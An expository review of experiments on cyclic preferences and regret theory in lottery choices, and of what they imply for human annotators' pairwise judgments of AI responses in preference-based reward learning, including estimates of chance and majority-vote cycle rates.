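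which is negative, because regret aversion makes one large gap count for more than the two smaller gaps inside it. The same is true of the other two columns. The three advantages therefore have a negative total, so they cannot all be positive.

The 200 participants each answered the three questions for five sets of lotteries. Of the 1,000 resulting sets of answers, 169 formed the predicted cycle and 35 the opposite one. For the lotteries above, the split was 28 to 1. The predicted cycle was more common than the opposite one in all ten sets that Loomes and colleagues used, and the difference was significant in seven. Among the participants, 98 cycled only in the predicted direction, 19 only in the other, 11 in both, and 72 never cycled. Carelessness seems an unlikely explanation, since participants could look through the whole booklet and change their answers, and the three related questions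 were on the same page in eight of the ten sets.

Regret theory also predicts that the cycle reverses when the payoffs are losses. If the amounts in the table were losses, every gap would change sign, and the theory would allow only the cycle in which people choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Loomes and Taylor (1992), in *Non-transitive Preferences over Gains and Losses*, designed an experiment to test this prediction.

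Loomes and his co-authors argued in 1991 that random error could not explain the imbalance, but it can if some questions are harder than others. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty*, illustrate this with another of the 1991 sets, in which 23 of 100 people gave the predicted cycle and nobody gave the opposite one. The answers fit perfectly if 23% of people have cyclic preferences and nobody makes errors. They fit almost as well if everyone has transitive preferences and the error rates on the three questions are 1%, 9% and 31%, so we can't tell which explanation is right from a single round of answers.

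### When one column becomes two

The way the booklet displayed the lotteries might also explain the cycles. For the choice between A and B, it showed three columns, so B's £7.50 appeared twice. For the choice between B and C, it merged the first two columns, so the £7.50 appeared once. An event-splitting effect is a change in choice caused by displaying one event as two, with the odds and outcomes unchanged. If people give a payoff more weight when they see it twice, B will look better against A than it does against C.

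Birnbaum and Schmidt used a model of attention, with parameters taken from earlier experiments, to work out how this would affect someone who values each lottery on its own.

| Choice | Columns shown | Value of each lottery |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1–40, 41–70, 71–100 | A 4.33, B 5.33 |
| B or C | 1–70, 71–100 | B 3.79, C 5.00 |
| A or C | 1–40, 41–100 | A 5.01, C 5.00 |

Splitting the 7.50 raises the value of B, and splitting the 3 lowers the value of A. The person picks B over A, C over B and, narrowly, A over C. These choices form the complete regret cycle, even though the person never compares one lottery's payoffs with another's.

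Starmer and Sugden tested this in four further experiments, reported in *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices* (1998). They again found more predicted cycles than opposite ones, both with the original displays and when they controlled for event-splitting. With top prizes of £18, £8 and £4, for instance, 12.2% of participants gave the predicted cycle and 2.2% the opposite one in the original display, compared with 11.1% and 3.3% when the columns stayed the same throughout.

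Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*, objected that different groups of people had seen the two displays. The question about A and B was identical in both, yet significantly fewer people in the second group chose B. If that group was more cautious, its caution could have hidden an event-splitting effect. Humphrey therefore gave all the displays to the same 80 people, with three different sets of payoffs, which gave 240 sets of answers for each display.

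| How often B's payoff appeared | Predicted cycles | Opposite cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Twice against A, once against C | 39 | 4 |
| Twice in both choices | 27 | 0 |
| Once in both choices | 24 | 3 |

On these totals, event-splitting could account for about a third of the cycles in the first row, but not for the imbalance, which is just as clear in the other two rows. The drop in the number of cycles is also uncertain, because it was statistically significant for only one set of payoffs, where cycles fell from 14 to 6. Humphrey also checked the questions one by one and found significant event-splitting effects in only 2 of 21 comparisons. Raising the expected payoffs by 75% made little difference to how often people violated transitivity.

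Unequal errors remained a possible explanation. Humphrey repeated two of the sets later in the session and found much the same imbalance, but he counted the cycles in each round rather than the people who gave the same cycle twice.

### Asking the same people twice

Birnbaum and Schmidt did count those people. They gave lotteries A, B and C, with dollars in place of pounds, to 314 students in California and 103 in Hannover. Every question showed each lottery in three columns, and they asked each question twice, swapping the positions of the two lotteries. Their results were very different from the earlier ones for the same payoffs.

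| Experiment | People | Predicted cycle | Opposite cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loomes and colleagues | 100 | 28% | 1% |
| Starmer and Sugden | 90 | 19% | 7% |
| California, first answers | 313 | 8% | 6% |
| California, second answers | 313 | 7% | 9% |
| Hannover, first answers | 103 | 6% | 7% |
| Hannover, second answers | 103 | 6% | 6% |

Only two of the Californian students gave the predicted cycle both times, and four gave the opposite cycle both times. Birnbaum and Schmidt used the changes in students' answers to estimate error rates of 13% to 16% per question. After allowing for these errors, they estimated the rate of true cycles, counting both directions, at 3%, which was not significantly different from zero. The estimate for Hannover was 7%, which was significant, but three students there repeated the predicted cycle and two repeated the opposite one. On a second set, with prizes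 of 18, 8 and 4, the Hannover estimate was 2%.

Incentives were weaker than in 1991. In California ten students received a prize, and in Hannover everyone got €5 whatever they chose. Students with little at stake may answer more carelessly, but it isn't obvious why that would remove cycles in only one direction.

### Lotteries fitted to each person

All these researchers gave every participant the same lotteries. Regret theory also allows transitive choices, so the payoffs may have been right for producing cycles in only a few participants. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, first measured each person's regret function and then built lotteries on which the theory predicted that person would cycle.

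Their 54 participants were students in Rotterdam. In the first stage, the researchers found the amount x₁ that made a student indifferent between two lotteries. One paid x₁ with a probability of one-third and €11 otherwise. The other paid €20 with a probability of one-third and €16 otherwise. The advantage of x₁ over €20 must then exactly make up for getting €11 instead of €16. The researchers next replaced the €20 with x₁ to find x₂, and continued in the same way up to x₅. Each increase makes up for the same €5 shortfall, so under regret theory the increases are equal in value. The average amounts for x₁ through x₅ were €33, €46, €61, €76 and €90.

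The second stage measured how much weight students gave to wider gaps. Students compared a lottery that paid x₄ with probability p and €20 otherwise with one that paid x₃ with probability p and z otherwise. The first lottery is better by one step with probability p, and the second is better by the gap between z and €20 the rest of the time. When p is three-quarters, the one-step advantage is three times as likely, so a student who is indifferent must give the other gap three times the weight of one step. The average z was €42.70, which is less than two steps above €20, so students gave a gap of under two steps three times the weight of a one-step gap.

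That is regret aversion, and 35 of the 50 students whose answers the researchers kept showed it. In 2010, two of the three researchers, working with Enrico Diecidue, had also found a disproportionate aversion to large regrets.

The third stage put each student's own amounts into 14 sets of three lotteries. One of the sets had this form, with equally likely states:

| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
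|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₄ | x₄ | x₂ |
| B | x₂ | x₅ | x₃ |
| C | x₃ | x₃ | x₄ |

A is two steps better than B in state 1 and one step worse in each of the other states, and the same pattern holds between B and C and between C and A. Regret theory therefore predicts that anyone with a convex function will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Yet on average only 4% of students gave the predicted cycle, and 6% gave the opposite one. When Baillon and colleagues simulated regret-averse people who made errors, at least a quarter of the answers formed cycles, and about half did under the more realistic settings. In nearly all the simulations, the predicted cycle was much more common than the opposite one.

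The students with more convex functions did not produce more of the predicted cycles either. Among students whose functions differed significantly from a straight line, the direction of the cycles tended to follow the curvature, but none of these students cycled on more than three of the 14 sets.

The measurements may have picked up something other than regret, which would explain why people showed regret aversion in them but not in their choices. In prospect theory, the best-known rival to expected utility, people value each lottery on its own but overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Under that theory, the average answer at 75% is what someone would give if they treated a 75% chance as about 64%, with no regret involved. Each student's measured probability weights predicted choices in the third stage better than the regret functions did, though still far from perfectly.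 A convex regret function is therefore weaker evidence of regret than it seems.

The test's measurements used lotteries with two payoffs, while its final choices used lotteries with three. In theory this makes no difference, but the researchers acknowledge that people may use simple shortcuts when a choice gets more complicated.

### The highest rates of cycling

Butler and Pogrebna obtained far more cycles than anyone else in this dispute. Their lotteries had three equally likely payoffs, always listed separately, so event-splitting could not have affected the result. One set was:

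| Lottery | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 |

When 100 students at the University of Warwick made these three choices, 59% of them gave a cycle the first time and 60% the second. These rates are hard to explain as noise. Someone with one fixed ranking who errs no more than half the time on any question can cycle at most half the time. Someone who never errs but draws a new transitive ranking for each question can cycle at most a third of the time. Thirty-one students gave the same three answers in both rounds, and 26 of them were repeating a cycle.

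This set was exceptional, and 19 of 27 people had also cycled on it in a small pilot. Across the ten main sets, 26.5% of the answers were cyclic, compared with only 6% in a control set resembling the lotteries of older preference-reversal experiments. Students repeated their whole pattern of answers on 366 of 1,000 occasions, and 117 of the repeated patterns were cycles.

The design was based on the rule of always picking the lottery more likely to pay more. Someone who followed it would choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Nearly three-quarters of the cycles ran the other way, which regret theory would allow if the payoffs in each column of the table came up together. But each lottery had its own independent draw, so there was no shared state in which a student could compare what X paid with what Z would have paid. The result is therefore much better evidence that cycles exist than that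 regret produces them, though it does not rule out every theory related to regret theory, because Fishburn's utility allows cycles between independent lotteries.

The students also ranked all three lotteries at once, and these rankings point towards menu dependence. In the direct choice between Y and Z, 64.5% of answers favoured Z and 35.5% favoured Y. If every answer followed some transitive ranking, at most 35.5% could have put Y first out of three, but 48.5% did. Offering X as well seems to have made the sure £10 more attractive.

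Birnbaum's 2023 experiment used the four Warwick sets with the most cycles and had 220 students judge each problem four times. He made the lotteries share states, and his instructions drew attention to the contrast between payoffs in each state. Both changes should have encouraged regret, yet he estimated only about 3% true cycles, with about 2% in the regret direction and 1% in the direction of the more probable winner. The Warwick data for the same four sets give a combined estimate of 44%. On X, Y and Z, four of the 220 students repeated a cycle within the first block of questions and three within the second.

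Some of that fall was to be expected, because the four highest of eleven results are likely to be high partly by luck, which a new sample would not repeat. But luck alone could hardly raise a rate of 3% to 44%, and Birnbaum has no firm explanation for the rest. He had added some questions in which one lottery was plainly better than the other, and he thinks these may have changed how students approached the choices. If so, the cycles at Warwick were real but depended on the other questions in the experiment.

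### What response times can reveal

Repeating a question helps separate preferences from errors, but the analysis still needs a model of how errors arise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues try to use weaker assumptions by also looking at response times. People tend to answer easy questions quickly and hesitate when two options seem almost equally good, so a slow choice is more likely to be a mistake.

To make this exact, suppose that each time a person compares x with y, the momentary strength of preference S is the true strength v(x, y) plus noise that averages zero. The person picks x if S is positive and y if it is negative, and answers faster the further S is from zero. Choosing x within two seconds then means that S was above some level c, and choosing y within two seconds means that it was below −c. The test asks whether, for every time limit t,

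P(x chosen within t) ≥ P(y chosen within t).

If so, S is above c at least as often as it is below −c, for every c. Its average, v(x, y), therefore cannot be negative, whatever the shape of the noise. If the inequality is also strict for some t, the person must truly prefer x.

Suppose someone chooses x over y 60% of the time. If their choices of y are mostly slow, those choices look like errors made when the two options seemed nearly equal, and the test indicates a preference for x. If their fastest choices are mostly of y, the test is inconclusive, because a few strong preferences for y might outweigh many weak ones for x.

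The method also handles preferences that shift between occasions, which can make a transitive person fail weak stochastic transitivity. Even if a person's scores for the options vary from moment to moment, the average difference between two options equals the difference between their average scores. These averages put the options in a single order, so the test cannot find a cycle if its assumption about speed is right.

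Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the response-time test to two existing experiments with repeated lottery choices, one by Davis-Stober and colleagues and one by Kalenscher and colleagues. On average, participants violated weak stochastic transitivity on 20.6% of the potential cycles in the first and 15.4% in the second. These percentages are upper limits on the share of cycles that pass the test, since every cycle that passes also violates weak stochastic transitivity, but a cycle can violate it without passing.

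Two participants in the second experiment show how the test uses response times to identify true cycles. One chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of cases, and the $425 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 in 90% of cases, but chose the $450 gamble over the $400 gamble in 60% of cases. The response times confirmed all three preferences, so the test counts this as a true cycle. Another participant's choices also formed a cycle, with majorities of 55%, 80% and 60%, but the response times did not confirm the last preference.

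A simpler check uses response times. If cycles were mostly noise, at least one choice in each should be slow. The researchers called a choice fast if its average response time was below the participant's median. In the first experiment 54% of the violations consisted entirely of fast choices, and in the second 90% did. These all-fast violations make up 11.2% and 13.9% of all potential cycles. The full test also led the researchers to conclude that a substantial proportion of the violations reflect truly cyclic preferences.

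In the most common cycles, participants repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for a much larger prize, which returned them to the gamble they had started with.

This is the best evidence that some people's cycles are more than error, but it depends on the assumption that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. Someone who applies a rule of thumb, such as taking the bigger prize whenever the chances look similar, may answer quickly without caring much about the outcome. The test would then detect a stable habit that still produces cycles a score cannot represent, though the person might not defend those choices.

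### Is regret the cause?

In *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices*, Starmer and Sugden found that cycles were more frequent and ran more heavily in one direction when a table lined up the two lotteries' payoffs state by state than when each lottery was described separately. In several of their sets, the predicted cycle made up about 19.5% of answers with such tables and about 9% without them. This supports the idea, shared by regret theory and salience theory, that people compare payoffs within states.

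To anticipate regret, people must also expect to find out what they missed. In the 1991 experiment, anyone who opened the envelope could look up what the rejected lottery would have paid on that ticket. Humphrey points out that in many of his own questions, participants would never have learned this. Their choices still cycled in the predicted direction, so he doubted that regret caused them.

The direction of the cycles is not consistent either. If the winning tickets overlap as they did in the 1991 lotteries, regret theory allows the cycle that response times confirmed in Kalenscher's data, but it rules out the one that Tversky's students produced. The students preferred the larger prize when they compared neighbouring gambles in the series, and the better chance of winning when they compared the first with the last. Day and Loomes (2010), in *Conflicting violations of transitivity and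 where they may lead us*, found both patterns in the same sample under the same experimental conditions, and regret aversion can explain at most one of them.

The most direct test of regret, which doesn't require cycles, is to keep each lottery's payoffs and probabilities the same and change only which payoffs occur together. This should make no difference to someone who values each lottery on its own. But it changes the payoff gaps within states, so it should matter to anyone who feels regret or whose attention goes to large gaps. Earlier researchers had reported such correlation effects, but the economists Loewenfeld and Zheng found that these effects largely vanish once the displays control for event-splitting. In a 2026 paper, the two economists did find an aggregate effect, but it ran opposite to regret theory and came from a minority of participants. In the notation of regret theory,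 those people have a Q that flattens as gaps widen.

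## Does regret theory apply to people comparing AI responses?

The experiments on regret cycles asked people to choose lotteries for themselves. Regret theory assumes that each option's outcome is uncertain, that the same state of the world determines both outcomes, and that people think about what the rejected option would have given them. It also assumes that the person choosing receives the outcome, whereas annotators usually judge responses meant for someone else. How far annotation meets the first three conditions depends on the task.

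| Task | Uncertain outcome? | Shared states? | Does the annotator know what the rejected option would have given? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging two essays | No | Not applicable | Yes, before choosing |
| Choosing between two pieces of advice with unknown results | Yes | Often | Only by imagining it |
| Comparing two clips of a robot | Only for what happens after the clip | Rarely | Yes for the clip, no for what follows |

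An annotator can read both essays in full, so there is only one state. The regret rule then favours A when Q(u(A) − u(B)) is positive, which is exactly when u(A) is greater than u(B). The choices follow the score u, so they cannot be cyclic, however strong the regret. There can be several states if the annotator is unsure who will read the essay. For example, an annotator who imagines a beginner, a student and an expert could treat the three readers as three states, each with its own payoff.

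Regret theory best fits comparisons between responses that give advice. Suppose a user asks whether to fix a mortgage rate, and one response recommends fixing it while the other recommends waiting. Next year's interest rates will determine how well each recommendation works, and the user can then work out what the rejected one would have saved. But the annotator won't be paying the mortgage and will probably never hear what happened.

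The robot clips show what the robot did, so little is uncertain except what would have happened next. The two clips may also start from different positions, in which case no common event links their outcomes.

### Does expecting to find out change choices?

If regret guides people's choices, they should choose differently when they expect to learn what a rejected gamble would have given. Psychologists have tested this since the 1990s. In *Consequences of regret aversion* (1996), people chose between a safe gamble and a risky one, knowing that they would learn the result of one particular gamble whatever they chose. They tended to choose that gamble, which let them avoid an unwelcome comparison with the other's result. *Consequences of Regret Aversion-2* (1997) reports that expected feedback also affected investment decisions and choices in a bargaining game.

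More recent results are harder to reconcile with regret theory. *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences* (Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues, 2026) reports seven experiments with 540 people. In most of them, people chose between a sure number of points and a gamble on 40 or 60 points with a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of winning. Each choice came up ten times in a row, either with or without feedback. Feedback made people take more risks. When the researchers announced the feedback in advance, the effect usually appeared on the first of the ten choices, before anyone could have learned from the results.

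Feedback on the chosen option alone had a similar overall effect, which Nasioulas and colleagues attribute to curiosity, since only the gamble had a result to discover. They infer that regret played a part when people learned both results, because the effect then grew with the chance of winning. In one such experiment, they estimated by regression that feedback multiplied the odds of gambling by 1.1 (not significant) when the chance of winning was 10% and by 2.6 when it was 90%.

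A convex Q predicts the opposite pattern. Suppose someone can gamble for 40 points or take a sure payment equal to the gamble's expected value. With a 10% chance of winning, the sure payment is 4, so the gamble comes out 36 ahead one time in ten and 4 behind otherwise. Someone who gives large regrets extra weight should gamble more when they expect to see both results. With a 90% chance, the sure payment is 36, so the gamble comes out 4 ahead nine times in ten and 36 behind otherwise, and the same person should gamble less. Nasioulas and colleagues propose instead that an option becomes more attractive the more often it comes out ahead. In its extreme form, this rule reverses the cycle in the three-state table. *Regret theory and risk attitudes* also reports that most people were regret-averse but did not show the risk attitudes the theory predicts.

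Feedback may matter less, or work differently, when people decide repeatedly. In *Limits on Regret as a Tool for Incentive Design*, Araujo, Imas and Wilson (2024) asked students how much money they would give up to enter a lottery. Some held a fixed ticket and would learn whether it had won even if they stayed out. Others received a ticket only if they entered. When students set one value for all 30 rounds, those with fixed tickets valued the lottery at 64.5% of its expected payout and the others at 58.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When students could change their valuation every round, those with fixed tickets started lower, at 81% compared with 92%, and the difference was statistically significant. Araujo and colleagues suggest this was because students without a fixed ticket had to enter to learn about the lottery, while the others could learn by watching. An online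 replication with 981 people found no effect of the fixed ticket. Annotators also make many judgments in a row, often online, so a small effect in single laboratory choices is weak evidence that regret guides their work.

Annotators may expect a different kind of feedback, such as a reviewer who marks each choice right or wrong. The reviewer's opinion then creates two states, and the payoff gap between right and wrong is the same size in both. If the annotator thinks the reviewer prefers A with probability p, and the gap is 1, the regret rule gives

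pQ(1) − (1 − p)Q(1) = (2p − 1)Q(1),

which is positive whenever p is above one-half. The annotator picks the response the reviewer is more likely to prefer, whatever the shape of Q. Cycles are still possible, for instance if the annotator thinks the reviewer is equally likely to rank the responses ABC, BCA or CAB, but regret aversion plays no part in them.

### Criteria in place of states

A comparison of two essays has no states, but it does have criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and completeness. In the additive difference model, which Tversky described in his 1969 paper, a judge compares two options one criterion at a time. Let x_i be the value of response x on criterion i. The judge prefers x to y when

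Σ_i φ_i(x_i − y_i) > 0.

Each function φ_i turns a gap between two responses into a strength of preference, and swapping the responses changes only the sign of the result. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) list regret theory as a case of this model.

Suppose an annotator gives three responses these marks:

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 9 | 20 |
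| B | 6 | 9 | 4 | 19 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |

If the annotator adds up the marks, the ranking is A, B, C. If the annotator cubes each gap before adding, A beats B by 109 and B beats C by 181, but C beats A by 34. C has the lowest total, but cubing makes its five-mark lead on accuracy outweigh A's leads of four on clarity and three on completeness.

Giving extra weight to large gaps does not always produce a cycle. With one criterion, the response with the higher mark always wins. With two criteria and the same curve φ for both, x beats y when φ(d₁) is greater than φ(−d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are x's leads on the two criteria. Since φ is increasing, this means d₁ + d₂ is positive, so the response with the higher total wins and the choices cannot be cyclic. The same argument applies to regret with two equally likely states.

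Two criteria can produce cycles if their curves differ by more than a change of scale. An annotator might overlook slight differences in accuracy and choose the better-written response, as Tversky's students overlooked small differences in the chance of winning, but choose the more accurate response when the gap is large. With three or more criteria that can vary freely, some set of responses will produce a cycle unless every φ_i is a straight line, in which case the model is a weighted sum of marks.

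Transitive choices are poor evidence that someone scores each response separately, because models that compare options by attribute can also predict them. *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (2020) derives a simpler version of Tversky's model that can predict either transitive or intransitive choices. Chorus's random regret minimisation, which also works this way, allows no cycles in pairwise choices.

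To test the additive difference model on annotators, a researcher would need the annotators' marks on each criterion as well as their overall choices. The researcher could then see whether large gaps get extra weight and use that to predict which sets of responses should form cycles, and in which direction. Without the marks, some choice of criteria and curves could fit almost any cycle.

### Regret as a shortfall from optimal behaviour

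Some research on training AI systems from human preferences uses "regret" in a different sense. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, define it as how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. They proposed that people prefer the clip with less regret, whereas the usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a wall but has not yet hit it when the clip ends, while in a second clip another car escapes a crash with a scrape. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip, but the first has the higher sum of rewards, because the scrape carries a penalty and the coming crash is not in the clip.

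Write V(x) for the most reward a robot could expect from position x onwards, and V(x, a) for the most it could expect if it first took action a. The regret of a clip is the sum over its steps

regret = Σ_t [V(x_t) − V(x_t, a_t)].

An optimal action adds nothing to the sum, and a mistake adds whatever it costs in expected reward. If chance plays no part in the task, the sum simplifies to V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end)), which takes account of the coming crash. The probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

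σ(regret(clip 2) − regret(clip 1)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with each clip's score equal to minus its regret. A clip's regret is the same whichever clip it is compared with, so the model is transitive. Knox and colleagues use the resulting ranking to prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind would identify the optimal behaviour.

A choice can involve one kind of regret without the other. In an example based on one from Knox and colleagues, a robot can take nothing or accept a gamble that gains 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the optimal choice and has a regret of zero even when it loses. Taking nothing has a regret of 0.5. In Loomes and Sugden's theory, by contrast, someone who gambled and lost would regret gambling, and someone who won would rejoice.

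Knox and colleagues tested their model on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who learned to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks brought smaller gains and costs. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. The researchers removed people who scored poorly on a test of the rules or who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

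| Model | Average loss on held-out preferences |
|---|---|
| Even odds on every pair | 0.69 |
| Sum of rewards | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

A model that gave every actual choice a probability of about 57% would have a loss of 0.57, compared with about 54% for a loss of 0.62. The improvement is modest, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Among pairs with the same difference in rewards, people still tended to prefer the route that left the van better placed. But both models give each route a single score, so the comparison can't show whether anyone's preferences were cyclic.

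The two models are equivalent when an annotator compares two responses to the same prompt. The prompt is the starting position, the response is the only action, and nothing follows it. The regret of a response is therefore V(prompt) minus its reward. V(prompt) is the same for both responses, so it cancels, leaving the difference in rewards that an ordinary reward model uses.

### Teaching people which rule to follow

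Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people choose instead of finding a model that fits their choices better. They used a similar delivery game and taught everyone its rewards first, so that any change in choices would come from how people used the rewards and not from what they valued.

| Method | More choices based on the sum of rewards? | More choices based on regret? |
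|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant figure beside each route | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it, then switch to a different game | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | Slightly | No significant change |

The first method used about 40 people per group, and the others used nine or ten. In the last experiment, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices towards the sum of rewards, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" made little difference. People who saw the neutral question already made choices that fitted the regret model fairly well, so there was less room to improve the fit.

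When the game changed, people who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned to add up rewards, but their choices matched the rule they had learned more often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think learning a demanding rule and then a second game tired them. In a version of the game with random teleports, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved choices significantly towards regret, although the researchers had designed the question to favour a different rule.

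These results are good evidence that choice rules are not fixed, at least in a small game whose rewards everyone knows. The size of the effects in other people is less certain, because most of the significance tests compared answers rather than people, so ten participants with about 50 answers each counted as nearly 500 observations. Following the assumed rule more closely also doesn't always produce a better reward function. People trained to add up rewards made choices that fitted that model better, but the rewards the researchers learned from those choices led to near-optimal behaviour less often than those learned from the untrained group.

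The pattern of annotators' choices may therefore partly reflect their instructions. Annotators who mark each criterion and add up the marks will give transitive answers if they follow the rule exactly, even if they would choose cyclically when asked only which response they prefer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test this, because every rule they taught gives each route a single score and they did not count cycles. An experimenter could give two groups of annotators the same sets of three responses, have one group choose by overall preference and the other by total marks, and compare how often each group's choices form a cycle.

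## How often do cycles appear in annotation data?

Detecting a cycle in an annotator's preferences requires that person's choices on all three pairs from a set of three responses. Few preference datasets contain them. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare two answers to their own prompt, so there is no third answer. InstructGPT's annotators gave rankings, which cannot contain cycles. Hui and Berberich (2021) point out in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* that when researchers split the pairs among many crowd workers, one worker is very unlikely to get all three pairs of a triple. Datasets with deliberately created cycles, such as the one in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), which changes the criterion from one pair to the next, cannot show how common cycles are.

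The researcher also needs to know how many cycles would arise by chance. Some annotators must answer the same questions twice so that the researcher can distinguish a stable cycle from a one-time mistake.

### How many cycles to expect by chance

Someone who guesses on three pairs produces a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles.

If annotators can also answer "equally good", the three comparisons among three responses have 27 possible outcomes. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, counts 13 of these as transitive, or 48%. Only two of the other 14 are cycles of strict preferences. Six consist of two ties and a preference, such as A tied with B, B tied with C, and A better than C. An annotator who scores each response separately would answer this way if the gaps in score between A and B and between B and C were too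 small to notice, but the gap between A and C was not. A dataset that allows ties can therefore have many violations of transitivity but hardly any cycles.

How often majority votes form cycles by chance depends on whether each voter's preferences are transitive. If five people each rank three items at random, their majority votes form a cycle 6.9% of the time. With four items, the chance that at least one of the four sets of three forms a cycle is 21.1%. That chance rises to 62.5% if the five people each toss a coin for every pair instead of ranking the items.

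People who are not guessing also produce cycles by mistake. Suppose someone has a fixed ranking, XYZ, and errs with probability e on each pair. A cycle appears if the person errs only on X and Z, or errs on both of the other pairs but not on that one. The total probability is

e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

Mistakes alone should therefore produce cycles at half the rate at which people contradict themselves, which is 2e(1 − e) in the true-and-error model.

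### Cycles in one person's choices

People can be quite inconsistent when they judge the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair came from a model with access to notes about the person, and the other came from the same model without the notes. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. They did so 74% of the time when they had called one answer much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

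If errors caused all the changes, the error rate was 20%, and annotators with perfectly transitive preferences would produce cycles on 16% of triples. The sample is small, so the 95% interval for the agreement rate is wide, from about 57% to 79%, which corresponds to cycle rates from 21% down to 11%. Some of the changes may instead have been ties the second time or real changes of mind. Still, a researcher who found cycles in 15% of triples from annotators like these would have no reason to think anyone's preferences were cyclic.

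*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) comes close to providing the data needed to measure how often cycles appear. Two groups of five professional graphic designers judged posters, logos, social media posts and other designs by four image-generating models. For each prompt, a designer saw the four images two at a time and picked the left or the right one on a single criterion, such as typography or colour harmony. There were nine criteria with 80 prompts each, and five designers judged each prompt, which gives 3,600 sets of choices by one designer on one prompt. The released data contain no intransitive triples.

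The designers are unlikely to have been this consistent. Someone with a fixed ranking who erred on only 1% of pairs would still produce a cycle on about 3% of four-image prompts, or more than 100 in 3,600. The choices were also not obvious, since any two designers agreed on only 55% to 61% of pairs, depending on the criterion.

The procedure is a more likely explanation for the missing cycles. Designers continued comparing images "until their ranking was settled", and the researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each designer's choices to produce a ranking. If the software skipped pairs whose answers followed from earlier choices, no cycle could occur. Amidei suggests skipping such pairs to save annotators' time. But Zhu and colleagues describe six comparisons for each set of four images, which would allow cycles, so this explanation isn't certain.

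Research on search engines provides a better measurement. Hui and Berberich cite an earlier study in which six trained judges compared web documents by their relevance to a query. Each judge saw every pair, and 99% of the triples were transitive. By the rule above, people who contradicted themselves about 2% of the time would produce cycles in 1% of triples, so both mistakes and cyclic preferences must have been rare. But whether a document is relevant to a query is closer to a factual question than whether one essay is better than another.

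Amidei proposes using transitivity to check annotators' consistency, because it doesn't require a second session. Amidei treats a cycle as a fault in the annotator, but warns that the check is less suitable when the criterion is as broad as overall quality, because annotators may then judge different pairs on different grounds. Reward-model annotators often get questions this broad. A developer who dropped annotators for cyclic answers could be removing people who weigh several criteria, as Kenneth May described, along with the careless ones.

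### Cycles in majority votes

The TASTE data contain each designer's ranking of the four images, so they are better suited to counting cycles in the majority vote of five designers. Zhu and colleagues compared the results with three other datasets, from which they repeatedly drew four items and five people at random.

| Items | Pairs on which two people agree | Prompts or samples with a majority cycle |
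|---|---|---|
| Designs: overall preference, first group | 58% | 15.0% |
| Designs: mood and tone | 57% | 12.5% |
| Designs: visual hierarchy | 56% | 8.7% |
| Designs: colour harmony | 55% | 13.8% |
| Designs: quality of typography | 56% | 7.5% |
| Designs: overall preference, second group | 58% | 15.0% |
| Designs: colours match the prompt | 57% | 11.3% |
| Designs: layout matches the prompt | 59% | 15.0% |
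| Designs: text matches the prompt | 61% | 6.2% |
| Sushi | 57% | 10.7% |
| Films | 61% | 14.6% |
| Photo-style AI images | 65% | 6.0% |
| Random rankings | 50% | 21.1% |

Across the nine design criteria, 84 of the 720 prompts (11.7%) had a majority cycle. This is clearly below the chance rate, although only four criteria were significantly below it individually. The rates for individual criteria ranged from 6% to 15%, which is no more variation than one would expect if they all had the same underlying rate. The table is therefore weak evidence that, for example, typography causes fewer cycles than colour harmony.

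Cycles were more common in overall preference (15.0%) than in the narrower criteria on average (10.7%). This may be because designers weighed the criteria differently, but it could also be chance. Each criterion had its own prompts, so nobody can check whether a cycle in overall preference came from a conflict between, say, layout and colour.

People agreed more about films than about sushi, but the film data contained more majority cycles, so more agreement does not guarantee fewer cycles. The film comparisons were derived from star ratings, in which ties are common, and any method of breaking ties adds some noise.

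The designers' cycles were also fragile. A transitive ranking can support at most two of the three majorities in a cycle, so five designers contribute at most ten votes to it. Three majorities need at least nine votes, which leaves at most one to spare, so at least two of the majorities must have been 3–2. The cycle would have broken if one designer in the majority had switched on either of those pairs. If designers change their answers about as often as the people who changed a third of theirs after three days, many of these cycles would disappear in a second session and new ones would appear.

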